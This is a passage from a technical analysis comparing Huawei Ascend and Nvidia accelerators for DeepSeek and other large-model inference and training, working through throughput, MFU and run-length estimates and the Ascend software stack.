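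Dividing by bandwidth instead reverses the ranking. The 910C generates 607 tokens/s for each TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 648 for the H100 and 694 for the H800 in DeepSeek's test profile. This measure is also imperfect because memory isn't the only limit in such a large decode group. With 96 conversations on each of 160 chips, the average expert receives about 480 tokens per step, even without counting guesses, and the 910C reaches its arithmetic limit at about 235. Arithmetic therefore limited the expert layers, while other steps were held up by memory or by other chips. Tokens per second at a stated latency is the safest figure for estimating capacity.

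### Kernels compared with whole models

The study also tests individual kernels, the small programs that each perform one operation. INT8 matrix multiplication reached 77% to 83% of a die's peak across six combinations of matrix sizes. These kernels used at most 0.33 TB/s of the die's 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so arithmetic was the limit. For attention, the step in which a model looks back at earlier tokens, Zuo and colleagues compared Huawei's kernel with DeepSeek's on the H800. When arithmetic was the limit, Huawei's kernel reached 65% of peak arithmetic and DeepSeek's reached 67%. When memory was the limit, Huawei's reached 84% of peak bandwidth and DeepSeek's reached 90%.

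Huawei's engineers can write kernels almost as efficient as those on Nvidia chips, at least for the operations that R1 uses most. But the chip reached 80% of its peak in matrix multiplication and only 28% in prefill with the whole model. Part of the difference comes from attention, which ran in BF16, where the chip's peak is half as high. Uneven expert loads lowered throughput by 15%. Chips also wait for data from each other, although the study's communication timings were better than those for the H800. Overlapping communication with calculation raised prefill throughput by 23% to 31%, which roughly indicates how much time was lost to waiting. A kernel result is therefore an upper bound on the whole model's efficiency, and multiplying a chip's peak by 80% would overestimate R1's prefill speed almost threefold.

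### The claim that a 910C reaches 60% of an H100

In February 2025, Tom's Hardware and other outlets reported that DeepSeek's researchers had found that the 910C delivers 60% of an H100's inference performance. The figure is often repeated, but the reports didn't give the model, number format, batch size or latency, so nobody can repeat the test or say whether it covered prefill, decode or both.

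Four months later, CloudMatrix-Infer reached about 90% of SGLang's H100 speed in both stages. Both findings can be right, since DeepSeek may have used early software that its engineers had not yet tuned. The 60% figure covers only inference, though people often apply it to training. It also differs from the ratio of the chips' arithmetic specifications, which is 76%. For serving a large mixture-of-experts model with well-tuned software, the 90% figure is the better starting point because it is more recent and better documented.

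### How far the Nvidia baseline has moved

The H100 was already an old chip by then, and results on its successors soon made the comparison outdated. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), from the group behind SGLang, reports 26,156 tokens/s per GPU in prefill and 13,386 in decode for the same family of models, with 2,000-token prompts. That is 4.6 times the 910C's prefill speed and 5.7 times the 2,360 tokens/s that Zuo and colleagues measured in decode with 2,048-token prompts. These ratios are rough because the two runs were not matched for latency or batch size.

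Much of the GB200's lead comes from number formats. LMSYS ran the experts in FP4, which the 910C doesn't support. With the experts in FP8 and attention in BF16, the GB200 reached 18,471 tokens/s in prefill and 9,087 in decode, which reduces its lead to 3.3x and 3.9x.

The GB300 is faster still. *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, from the vLLM serving project, reports that a GB300 processed R1 prompts eight times as fast as an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The GB300's peak arithmetic speed is only about seven times the H200's, even when comparing FP4 on the GB300 with FP8 on the H200, so some of the gain must come from settings, memory or software.

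Software updates can also quickly change the results for a single chip. SemiAnalysis retests chips as their software improves in its public benchmark, InferenceX. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report that a B200's throughput for the same power rose about 1.7-fold on DeepSeek V4 Pro in the six weeks after the model's release. A ratio between one chip's June result and another's April result could be off by that much because of software alone.

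### DeepSeek V4 on the Ascend 950

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and Huawei announced support for it on the 950PR and 950DT within hours. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned at the time that throughput would be limited until Huawei shipped large 950PR systems in quantity. The older 910C generation can also run V4, and SGLang's documentation has settings for serving the smaller version, V4-Flash, in INT8 with a 50 ms target.

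Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software ran V4 properly on the first day. They also praise Huawei for reporting decode speed as the time per decode step, which users can divide by the number of tokens a step yields with their own text. If a step takes 20 ms and yields 2.5 tokens, the time per token is 8 ms. Reporting speed this way avoids the assumed acceptance rate that makes the 2025 results hard to transfer.

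DeepSeek published its own figures on 1 December 2026, together with the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on the 950DT. The figures cover two hours of real traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The average request had 98,440 input tokens, the median user waited 277 ms for the first token, and text then arrived at 137.9 tokens/s.

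The 138 tokens/s in the headline of 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, is the speed of one user's stream. The headline presents it as the output of one card, but a card serves dozens of streams at once. The report also gives two prefill speeds per chip, 26,030 tokens/s without cached tokens and 929,600 with them. The lower speed is the one to compare with other prefill results. The higher one mostly reflects how often DeepSeek's users resend the same text, because it counts cached tokens, which the system already processed in an earlier request. These made up 97.2% of input tokens, so the chips had to process only about 2,760 of the 98,440 tokens in an average request.

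DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with a rival it didn't name. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, an article for the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, that at 80% load and off-peak prices, a 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour and the rival earned 318.1. 赵 concludes that the rival is probably a B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code lists that generation of Nvidia chips as its other supported hardware. DeepSeek charges the same for a token whichever chip produced it, so revenue is a rough measure of useful output. By that measure, the rival produces 2.7 times as much as the 950DT.

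Charts released with the code allow a more exact test. A contributor to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 read the values off them for the article *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*. Both chips ran the same model in groups of 64, with about 130,000 tokens of context, three guessed tokens per step and a 75% acceptance rate. In prefill, the B200 was 2.7 times as fast at every batch size. In decode, it went from 1.07 times as fast with 8 conversations per chip to 2.8 times as fast with 256.

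The article infers from this that the gap depends on how many people use a chip at once, and that DeepSeek's service, at 138 tokens/s per user, runs near 64 conversations per chip, where the B200 leads by a factor of 2.1. But at 64 conversations per chip, each 950DT user gets 131 tokens/s, while each B200 user gets 280. An operator who needs only 131 tokens/s per user would put more users on the B200. The right-hand columns below therefore compare the chips at equal speed per user, with the B200's throughput interpolated between the points on its chart.

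| Conversations per 950DT | Speed per user (tokens/s) | 950DT (tokens/s) | B200, same number of conversations | B200's lead | B200, same speed per user | B200's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 338 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 1.1 | about 8,400 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 294 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 1.2 | about 15,800 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 213 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 1.5 | about 22,100 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 131 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 2.1 | about 26,500 | 3.2 |
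| 128 | 71 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 2.6 | over 27,600 | over 3.0 |
| 256 | 39 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 2.8 | over 27,600 | over 2.8 |

Comparing the chips at equal speed per user removes almost all the variation. The B200 generates 3.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the 950DT wherever the charts allow a direct comparison. The top row is the least certain because the B200's speed per user changes little between 8 and 32 conversations, so a small error in reading the chart would shift the result. The figure of 93% of a B200 for the 950DT comes from a machine handling very few conversations.

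中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a stock-market site's summary of the same disclosure, puts the 950DT at 33% of the rival's performance in prefill and 42% in decode, so the rival leads by factors of 3.0 and 2.4. These figures differ modestly from the chart readings, and the decode figure may compare the chips at different speeds per user.

The B200's lead is well below its 5.6-fold advantage in FP8 arithmetic throughput, as given by 钛媒体, but above its twofold advantage in memory bandwidth. One reason it falls short of the arithmetic ratio is that DeepSeek's engineers have tuned the Ascend code thoroughly. 赵 reports that their attention kernel reaches 425 TFLOP/s in prefill and 372 in decode on the 950, or 98.5% and 86.1% of the chip's maximum. On a B200 it reaches 1,350 and 1,024, which would be 60% and 46% of the BF16 peak. Further tuning could therefore still speed up this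 kernel on the B200 but would gain little on the 950.

Those percentages also suggest that the chips in use are slower than Huawei announced. Dividing 425 by 0.985 and 372 by 0.861 gives a peak of about 432 TFLOP/s both times, presumably in BF16, compared with 500 if the BF16 peak is half the announced FP8 figure. For FP8, 钛媒体 lists 804 TFLOP/s instead of the announced 1,000. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that Huawei sells many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only some of the dies and memory stacks meet the target. An estimate for 950s in general should allow for a peak up to a fifth lower than announced.

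A few days after DeepSeek's comparison, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, made a more favorable one. It says its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens/s per 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). This compares different models on different chips, and a model that needs less work per token will run faster on any chip. V4.1 Flash generates 8,400 tokens/s on a 950DT at 64 conversations, about five times MiniMax's figure, so the choice of model and settings can easily affect speed more than the choice of chip.

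### Four Ascend chips to one Nvidia chip

In July 2026, a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors circulated online. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's "B-series" GPUs. The four-to-one ratio that people now often use for Ascend chips in general comes from this remark. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) tested the ratio from outside the company.

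Using a model of whole systems, Cunningham estimates that a GB300 has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of a 950DT across V4 Flash, V4 Pro and an AI model from the delivery company Meituan. In the same analysis, the two chips use about the same energy per token. Cunningham concludes that a four-to-one ratio is reasonable for planning, and perhaps slightly pessimistic about Huawei.

A second check in the same article is weaker and can't settle much. It compares an InferenceX result for a 72-GPU GB300 rack with a modelled fleet of 16,000 Ascend chips. The rack processes 79 billion tokens a day, or about 12,700 tokens/s per GPU, counting both input and output. The fleet could in theory process 6.9 trillion tokens a day, or about 5,000 tokens/s per chip, but Cunningham reduces that to between 3.1 and 4.8 trillion to allow for downtime and uneven demand. Cunningham then concludes that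 one Nvidia chip equals three to five Ascend chips. The Nvidia figure has no such reduction, and removing it from the Ascend figure lowers the ratio to about 2.5. Cunningham acknowledges that the test also favoured Nvidia by using shorter prompts and specially optimised software.

DeepSeek's December figures are better evidence because one company ran the same model on both chips. In those runs, one B200 was as fast as 2.7 950DTs in prefill and a little over 3 in decode. At those ratios, 16,000 950DTs would equal roughly 5,000 to 5,900 B200s, not 4,000. But Liang spoke five months earlier, before DeepSeek had finished tuning its Ascend software, and he may have meant other Ascend chips or the faster B300.

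The speed ratio over a 950DT should be higher for a GB300 than for a B200, because the GB300's B300 chip has more memory and higher FP4 throughput. The ratio would stay at about 3.2 if decode speed didn't benefit from these improvements, and would be about 4.8 if decode speed rose in proportion to FP4 throughput. A ratio of 4 is in the middle of that range. Cunningham's modelled ratio of 2.9 to 3.3 looks slightly low, since the B200 already has about that much of a lead.

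| Comparison in inference | Nvidia chip's lead | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H100 over 910C, R1 | 1.1 | Measured by different teams, with an assumed acceptance rate in decode |
| GB200 over 910C, R1 | 3.3–5.7 | Measured by different teams, at unmatched latencies |
| B200 over 950DT, V4.1 Flash prefill | 2.7 | Measured by DeepSeek, read off charts |
| B200 over 950DT, V4.1 Flash decode | 3.1–3.4 | Measured by DeepSeek, read off charts and interpolated |
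| Unnamed rival over 950DT, revenue | 2.7 | Calculated by DeepSeek from live traffic |
| GB300 over 950DT, three models | 2.9–3.3 | Modelled by Cunningham |
| GB300 over 950DT, V4.1 Flash decode | 3.2–4.8 | Extrapolated from the B200 |
| "B-series" over Ascend | 4 | Reported remark, with no published test |

For a service like DeepSeek's, a sensible central estimate is that it takes three 950DTs to match one B200 and three to five to match one GB300. These ratios apply only to inference with carefully tuned software.

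### A worked estimate for DeepSeek-R1 at 50 ms per token

Zuo and colleagues measured almost everything needed to estimate how many requests one CloudMatrix 384 can handle if every prompt has 4,096 tokens, every answer has 1,000, and users should wait no more than 50 ms per token.

The measured decode speed of 1,943 tokens/s applies to 256-token answers and needs a small correction for longer ones. A 1,000-token answer makes the context about 370 tokens longer on average during decoding. Doubling the prompt from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens reduced decode speed from 2,360 to 1,943 tokens/s, or by about 0.2 tokens/s for each additional token. Another 370 tokens should therefore reduce decode speed by about 75 tokens/s, to roughly 1,870.

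The next step is to divide up the chips. The decode group needs 160, and the remaining 224 make 14 prefill groups of 16.

- **Decode:** 160 × 1,870 = 299,200 tokens/s, or 299 answers per second.
- **Prefill:** 224 × 5,655 = 1,266,720 tokens/s, or 309 prompts per second.

The two stages are almost balanced, and the slower one, decode, limits the system to 299 requests per second. The balance depends on the mix of traffic. With 256-token answers, the decode chips would be idle most of the time, because prefill could still deliver only 309 prompts per second.

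A real service doesn't run at its limit all day. With an 80% load, as in DeepSeek's revenue figures, and 90% uptime, the system would handle about 215 requests per second, or 18.6 million a day. The measured speeds already account for utilization, so no further deduction is needed for it. However, an operator without Huawei's engineers may need to allow for weaker software. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of serving models on Ascend, reports that the standard open-source software on Ascend only partly matches the features of the Nvidia version.

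The result can be converted into H100s by comparing the total time one request takes on each chip. A 910C takes 0.72 seconds to process the prompt and 0.53 to generate the answer, or 1.26 when the unrounded times are added. An H100 at SGLang's speeds, with the same correction for longer answers, takes 1.13 seconds. Each 910C is therefore equivalent to 0.90 H100s, and the whole system to about 345. An estimate based on peak arithmetic speed alone would have been 292 H100s.

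A stricter latency target changes the estimate more than any of these corrections. At 15 ms per token, decode speed falls to 538 tokens/s and a request takes 2.58 chip-seconds instead of 1.26. The same system would then handle about half as many requests, even if the operator could divide the chips freely between the two stages.

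## Estimate training speed from measured runs

Each training step processes millions of tokens, so the matrix units seldom run short of work, unlike in decode, and peak arithmetic matters more than memory bandwidth. But thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step for weeks, and one slow or broken chip can delay all the others. The inference ratios therefore don't apply to training. There is less evidence on training, and most of it comes from Huawei and its partners, but it covers clusters of 2 to 8,192 chips.

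### The runs on record

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes the best-documented large run, in which Huawei's Pangu team trained the model of the same name on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations. Each chip had 64 GB of memory and each server held eight chips, which is consistent with the 910B.

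Much of the team's effort went into keeping the chips busy. The model is far too big for one chip, so the team divided its layers into eight stages on different chips, and each small batch of text passed from one stage to the next. At the start and end of every step, some stages have nothing to do. With p stages and n small batches, the idle share is:

**idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)**

Pangu Ultra ran 128 copies of the model side by side on 2,048 sequences per step, so each copy received 16. With one sequence per small batch, the stages would have been idle for 7 ÷ 23, or 30%, of the time. The team instead gave each chip six small slices of the model rather than one large one. This has the same effect on idle time as multiplying n by six, and it cut the idle share to 6.8%. MFU was then about 43%. Merging small operations and overlapping communication with calculation raised it to just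 over 52%.

The formula also explains why larger clusters tend to be less efficient. With twice as many chips and the same 2,048 sequences, each copy would receive only eight, and the idle share would nearly double, to 12.7%.

If the chips were 910B2s, which peak at 376 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 52% means each chip did 196 TFLOP/s of useful work. At that rate, the whole run would take 77 days without interruptions.

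Huawei's second large model is a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 30.0% and 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000 chips. The team started from 18.9% and 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips. The largest gains came from saving memory more selectively and removing delays in the CPUs that issue work to the accelerators. The paper says that more improvements are in development.

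Three studies from 2026 add results for newer software, and two of them used the 910C. Sun and colleagues, whose 19.1% MFU on 384 chips helped determine the 910C's peak, also trained a 7-billion-parameter dense model on 64 chips. Their software reached 48.0% MFU, compared with 35.7% for Megatron, a widely used training framework. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on CloudMatrix 384 hardware. The institute's engineers raised MFU from 11.67% with a public recipe to 34.22%.

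The third study, *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compares training software on Huawei and Nvidia chips rather than the chips themselves. It had an AI coding agent write a separate training program for each combination of model and chip, and tested each program against an established framework on the same hardware. For the dense model MiniCPM5-1B on two Ascend chips, the agent's program reached 46.4%, compared with 40.2% for Huawei's own MindSpeed framework.

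| Model | Type of run | Ascend chips | Tokens | MFU | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135B dense | Full pre-training | 8,192, probably 910B | 13.2 trillion | 52% | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718B | Pre-training | about 6,000 910B | – | 30% | Huawei |
| 7B dense | Test of 1,000 steps | 64 910C | 1.6 billion | 48% | Sun and colleagues |
| 505B MoE | Test, 21 steps measured | 384 910C | 66 million | 19% | Sun and colleagues |
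| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6T MoE | Post-training | 910C, number not given here | – | 34% | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute |
| MiniCPM5-1B, dense | Speed test | 2, version not named | – | 46% | He and colleagues |
| MiniCPM5-1B, dense | Last phase of pre-training | 32, version not named | – | 37% | He and colleagues |

### What "trained on Ascend" can mean

People say a model was trained on Ascend whether they mean pre-training, which starts from random parameters and usually takes trillions of tokens, or post-training, which adjusts an already trained model with far less data. The amount of computation can differ a hundredfold between them.

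Chen and colleagues, for example, describe the image-and-text model MindVL as "trained end-to-end on Ascend NPUs", but they started from existing language models, Qwen3 for the small version and DeepSeek-V3 for the large one. They then trained the large version on about 106 billion tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 140 times as many.

The work on DeepSeek-V4 is also post-training. The Shenzhen engineers took DeepSeek's pre-trained models and specialised them in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. They developed the method on the smaller V4-Flash and then applied it to V4-Pro, the model with the 34% MFU. The runs by He and colleagues fall in between. Their 1-billion-parameter run on Ascend resumed from a checkpoint at step 480,000 and continued for 48,000 steps, while a 130-million-parameter model went through every stage.

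A post-training run is still good evidence of speed, because each step involves the same kinds of calculation as in pre-training. It is weaker evidence that a cluster can run for months without serious trouble, which is a concern because DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a large run on Ascend. Huawei's Pangu models and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 are more relevant to reliability over long runs.

### The same kind of model on Nvidia chips

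The MiniCPM5-1B results from He and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the chips, although the study compared only software. The specialised, agent-written program reached 50.8% MFU on two H100s and 46.4% on two Ascend chips. The standard frameworks reached 48.5% and 40.2%, respectively. The H100's MFU was therefore 9% higher than the Ascend's with the agent-written program and 21% higher with the standard frameworks.

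The chips' actual speeds differ much more than that, because their peak speeds differ. The study calls the Huawei chip only an "Ascend 910", but some of the agent's code sets the number of matrix units to 20, which matches the version of the 910B with a peak of 295 TFLOP/s. If the chip was that version, it delivered 137 TFLOP/s and the H100 delivered 502, 3.7 times as much. If it was a 910B2, the ratio falls to 2.9.

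The comparison is similar for larger dense models. Meta reported in 2024 that it trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 43% MFU on 8,192 H100s, the same number of chips as Pangu Ultra. Huawei's MFU was higher, but each H100 did about 430 TFLOP/s of useful work, compared with about 196 for each 910B. A high MFU is easier to reach on a slower chip because each calculation takes longer, which gives the network more time to deliver the next data.

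These tests are too small to represent a large cluster. MindSpeed's MFU on MiniCPM5-1B fell from 40.2% on two Ascend chips to 33.6% on 32, and pre-training usually uses far more than 32 chips.

### Why mixture-of-experts models score lower

The best Ascend results come from dense models. Most large models today are mixtures of experts (MoE), which get lower results on Nvidia hardware too. On H100s, He et al. reached 51.2% with an 8-billion-parameter dense model but only 27.6% with a 16-billion-parameter MoE model that uses 3 billion parameters per token.

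Memory is one reason MoE models reach a lower MFU than dense ones. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and the optimizer's running averages. A 718-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 11.5 TB, enough to fill 180 chips with 64 GB each before storing any intermediate results. Yet it does less than a third as much arithmetic per token as the dense Pangu Ultra. To save memory, Sun and colleagues recomputed intermediate results in 47 of their MoE model's 51 layers, which added roughly 30% more arithmetic that MFU doesn't count.

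Chips also lose time to communication. In every MoE layer, tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. In the same run, the chips spent 31.4% of each step waiting for communication. Moving tokens to and from experts took 19.5% of the step, and the optimizer's traffic took 7.8%.

Experts also receive uneven amounts of work, and the whole group waits for the busiest chip. Huawei's engineers predicted which experts would be popular and moved them between chips during training, which raised MFU by a tenth. They kept every token, although training would have been faster if they had discarded tokens whenever an expert was full. In their test, discarding would have dropped about 8% of the tokens sent to experts in the 718-billion-parameter model, and smaller models trained that way learned less well.

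CloudMatrix's fast network reduces the delay from expert traffic, but other bottlenecks remain. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that communication took 52% of the chips' time in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro run before tuning, but expert traffic made up only 14.5% of that communication time. The rest came mostly from dividing individual layers among chips and passing results between pipeline stages. V4's unusual attention method was also slow. Its backward-pass kernel took 17% of computing time, most of it spent moving data or determining which data to fetch.

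Engineers removed much of this waste by dividing attention layers among fewer chips, preparing the next data while the chips were calculating, and rewriting slow kernels. They reached 34%, compared with the 28% that He and colleagues reached on H100s with a much smaller mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. MoE training on Ascend can therefore be reasonably efficient, but a less expert team could lose much of the threefold gain over the public recipe.

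### How MFU can mislead

MFU looks like a simple percentage, but its numerator and denominator both depend on choices that a headline figure doesn't reveal.

MFU depends on which chip's peak is used. Pangu Ultra's 196 TFLOP/s is 52% of the 910B2's peak, 49% of the 910B1's and 55% of the 910B2C's. The choice of number format changes MFU more. DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million H800 hours. That works out at 343 TFLOP/s per chip. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, so its MFU is 17% against the FP8 peak, but many people would divide by the BF16 peak and get 35%.

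The rule of six operations per parameter also leaves out attention. At a length of 4,096 tokens, He and colleagues calculate that attention makes up 6% of the operations in an 8-billion-parameter model but 26% in one with 130 million. Their count includes only half of the possible pairs of tokens, because a token cannot attend to later ones. Sun and colleagues count the same way. Counting all pairs would raise the MFU of MiniCPM5-1B on Ascend from 46% to about 54% without making training any faster.

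Multiplying the token speed by the operations per token can reveal that the operation count wrongly includes inactive experts. If all 718 billion parameters were counted, Pangu Ultra MoE's token speed would imply about 1,020 TFLOP/s per chip, nearly three times the 910B2's peak.

The same check shows that Huawei's published figure of 30% of peak is about twice what its token speed implies. A speed of 1.46 million tokens per second on 6,144 chips (the likely meaning of "6K") is 238 tokens per second per chip. Multiplied by 6 × 39 billion operations per token, that gives 56 TFLOP/s, or 15% of the 910B2's peak. The starting point of 18.9% is also about twice what its token speed implies, so a typo in one number can't be the cause. Counting attention in full would add about a quarter to the operations if the model uses heads of the same size as DeepSeek's. A slower version of the 910B would explain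 some more of the difference, but the two together don't quite account for all of it.

Token speed is therefore the safer number for an estimate. An H800 processed six times as many tokens per second as a 910B, after adjusting for the small difference in active parameters. The MFU figures alone, 30% for Huawei and 35% for DeepSeek, would imply that it was about three times as fast.

Short tests leave out other losses. The 19.1% result from Sun and colleagues covers steps 30 to 50, which took less than three minutes. A full run also has to save checkpoints, test the model and change training settings. For example, Pangu Ultra's last phase used only 96 sequences per step, each up to 128,000 tokens long. That is fewer than the 128 copies of the model in the main phase, so the team must have arranged the chips differently, and the MFU could have been quite different too.

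Failures waste the most training time in the largest clusters. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours, but still trained productively more than 90% of the time. If Ascend chips failed equally often, a cluster of 50,000 would be interrupted about every hour. If finding the fault, restarting and repeating the lost steps took 15 minutes each time, 75% of the time would remain productive, compared with 40% if it took 36 minutes.

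### How long did LongCat-2.0 take?

Those two percentages make a sensible range for LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model from Meituan. The company gives 48 billion active parameters, 35 trillion training tokens and a cluster of about 50,000 chips. That the chips belong to the 910B class is an inference. The number of operations follows directly:

**6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵**

Dividing this by the cluster's delivered performance gives the length of the run.

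At an MFU of 30%, a 910B2 does 113 TFLOP/s of useful work, so 50,000 of them do 5.64 million TFLOP/s. Without interruptions, the run would take 1.79 million seconds, or 21 days. It would take 28 days if 75% of the time was productive and 52 days if 40% was.

The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions about the chip and its speed.

| Assumption | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | Days without interruptions | Days at 75% productive | Days at 40% productive |
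|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B2 at 30% MFU | 113 | 21 | 28 | 52 |
| Slowest 910B (280 TFLOP/s) at 30% MFU | 84 | 28 | 37 | 69 |
| 910B at Pangu Ultra MoE's token speed | 56 | 42 | 56 | 105 |
| 910C at 30% MFU | 226 | 10 | 14 | 26 |

The third row is the most cautious because it uses a measured speed for a similar model on about 6,000 chips and doesn't rely on the doubtful 30%. It doubles the estimate to between 56 and 105 days. But Huawei measured that speed in early 2025, and the later results on DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggest that the software has improved since. One to three months is a fair range if the chips are 910Bs.

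A count of tokens per second, or the run's start and end dates, would narrow the estimate considerably. For instance, if the run took 60 days on 910B2s, the MFU multiplied by the productive share of the time must have been about 10%. That could mean a 30% MFU with two-thirds of the time lost, or a 15% MFU with one-third lost. It would also help to know whether the run used all 50,000 chips throughout, since a company may quote the size of its whole cluster but use part of it for other jobs.

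Training LongCat-2.0 took slightly fewer operations than training Pangu Ultra, which Huawei did on 8,192 chips, a sixth as many. LongCat-2.0 is therefore important mainly for the size of its cluster. A developer other than Huawei appears to have trained one model on tens of thousands of Chinese chips, which is much harder than performing the same number of operations on 8,192 chips over a longer time.

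### Is a GB300 eight to ten times as fast?

In modelled estimates, a GB300 trains 8 to 10 times as fast as a 910C or a 950DT. Its lead in peak arithmetic throughput is smaller. In BF16, the GB300's chip has 3.0 times the peak throughput of a 910C and probably 4.5 times that of a 950DT. If the GB300 trains in FP8, its lead over the 910C doubles to 6.0 times, because the 910C has to stay in BF16. Its lead over the 950DT remains 4.5 times, because the 950DT also supports FP8.

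The estimate holds only if the GB300 also achieves a larger fraction of its peak performance than the Ascend chips do, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 against the 910C and 1.8 to 2.2 against the 950DT. On MiniCPM5-1B, the H100's advantage in this fraction was only a factor of 1.1 to 1.2, though that was a small dense model in BF16.

DeepSeek-V3's training run is a better comparison for large MoE models. If a GB300 used the same share of its FP8 peak as the H800s did in that run, it would deliver about 780 TFLOP/s. The next table shows this figure divided by the training speeds of MoE models on Ascend.

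| Ascend result | Useful TFLOP/s per 910C | Implied lead of a GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tuned | 242–257 | 3.0–3.2 |
| 505B MoE, Sun and colleagues | 135 | 5.8 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, counting two 910Bs as one 910C | 111 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, public recipe | 82–88 | 8.9–9.5 |

The V4-Pro rows use the reported MFU and a peak of 706 to 752 TFLOP/s, so their speeds would be too high if the engineers overcounted operations. The models also differ, and the GB300 speed is a projection. A GB300 has much faster links than an H800 and could well exceed 780 TFLOP/s.

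Even so, an 8- to 10-fold lead for the GB300 fits a 910C running public software with little tuning. To be that far ahead of the tuned V4-Pro run, a GB300 would have to deliver about 1,900 to 2,600 TFLOP/s. That is 43% to 57% of its FP8 peak, around three times the share that DeepSeek got from the H800. A 3- to 7-fold lead is more realistic for expert teams.

None of these training runs used a 950DT, so its figure has to come from the specifications. The GB300's announced peak is 4.5 times the 950DT's, and the lower peaks implied by DeepSeek's inference figures raise that ratio to between 5.2 and 5.6. After allowing for the H100's 10% to 20% advantage in MFU, matching a GB300 in training would take about five to seven 950DTs, somewhat more than the three to five needed in inference. The 8-to-10 estimate could still be right for the 950DT if its training software is immature, or if developers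 on Nvidia chips move much of their training to FP4, where the GB300's peak is three times its FP8 peak.

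## Allow for immature software

The tuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro run got almost three times as much work out of each 910C as the public recipe did. Most of the measured results so far come from expert teams like that one, many of them Huawei's own, and an ordinary company with the same chips will usually get less. The software correction allows for this difference:

**expected performance = tuned result × software factor**

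A factor of 0.7 means that a user gets 70% of the speed the experts got. The factor applies when an estimate extends a tuned result, such as CloudMatrix-Infer's 1,943 tokens/s, to other users or models. Throughput that users measured themselves needs no correction. Crashes and restarts belong in the uptime term.

Comparisons with Nvidia need to discount the performance of both companies' chips, since ordinary Nvidia customers don't match the experts either. When He and colleagues trained MiniCPM5-1B, the standard framework reached 87% of the specialised program's speed on Ascend and 95% on the H100. An ordinary Ascend user therefore lost 13% of the specialised program's speed, but Ascend's speed relative to the H100 fell by only about 9%.

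### From model code to the chip

CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) is Huawei's software layer for Ascend. Huawei first released it in 2018, according to Epoch AI, more than a decade after Nvidia's CUDA. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, the standard framework for AI research, rather than directly for CANN, and several layers of software turn those models into instructions for the chip.

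| Layer | What it does | On Ascend | On Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework adapter | Matches PyTorch's operations to kernels | torch_npu | Part of PyTorch |
| Serving engine | Batches users' requests and manages memory | vLLM-Ascend, a plugin | vLLM |
| Graph compiler | Records or merges sequences of operations | ACL Graph | CUDA Graph, TorchInductor |
| Operator library | Supplies ready-made kernels | CANN's operator library | cuBLAS, cuDNN |
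| Communication library | Exchanges data between chips | HCCL | NCCL |
| Runtime and driver | Allocate memory and start kernels | CANN runtime, Ascend driver | CUDA runtime and driver |

When a model runs a matrix multiplication, torch_npu finds the matching kernel in CANN's library, and the runtime starts it. This works well for common operations. A new kind of layer often has no kernel of its own, so PyTorch runs it as many simple steps, one at a time (eager execution). Each step reads its input from memory and writes its result back, even if the next step uses that result immediately.

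On Nvidia chips, TorchInductor can merge such steps into one kernel automatically. vLLM-Ascend can't use TorchInductor. Its ACL Graph records a sequence of kernels and replays it with less overhead, but doesn't merge them.

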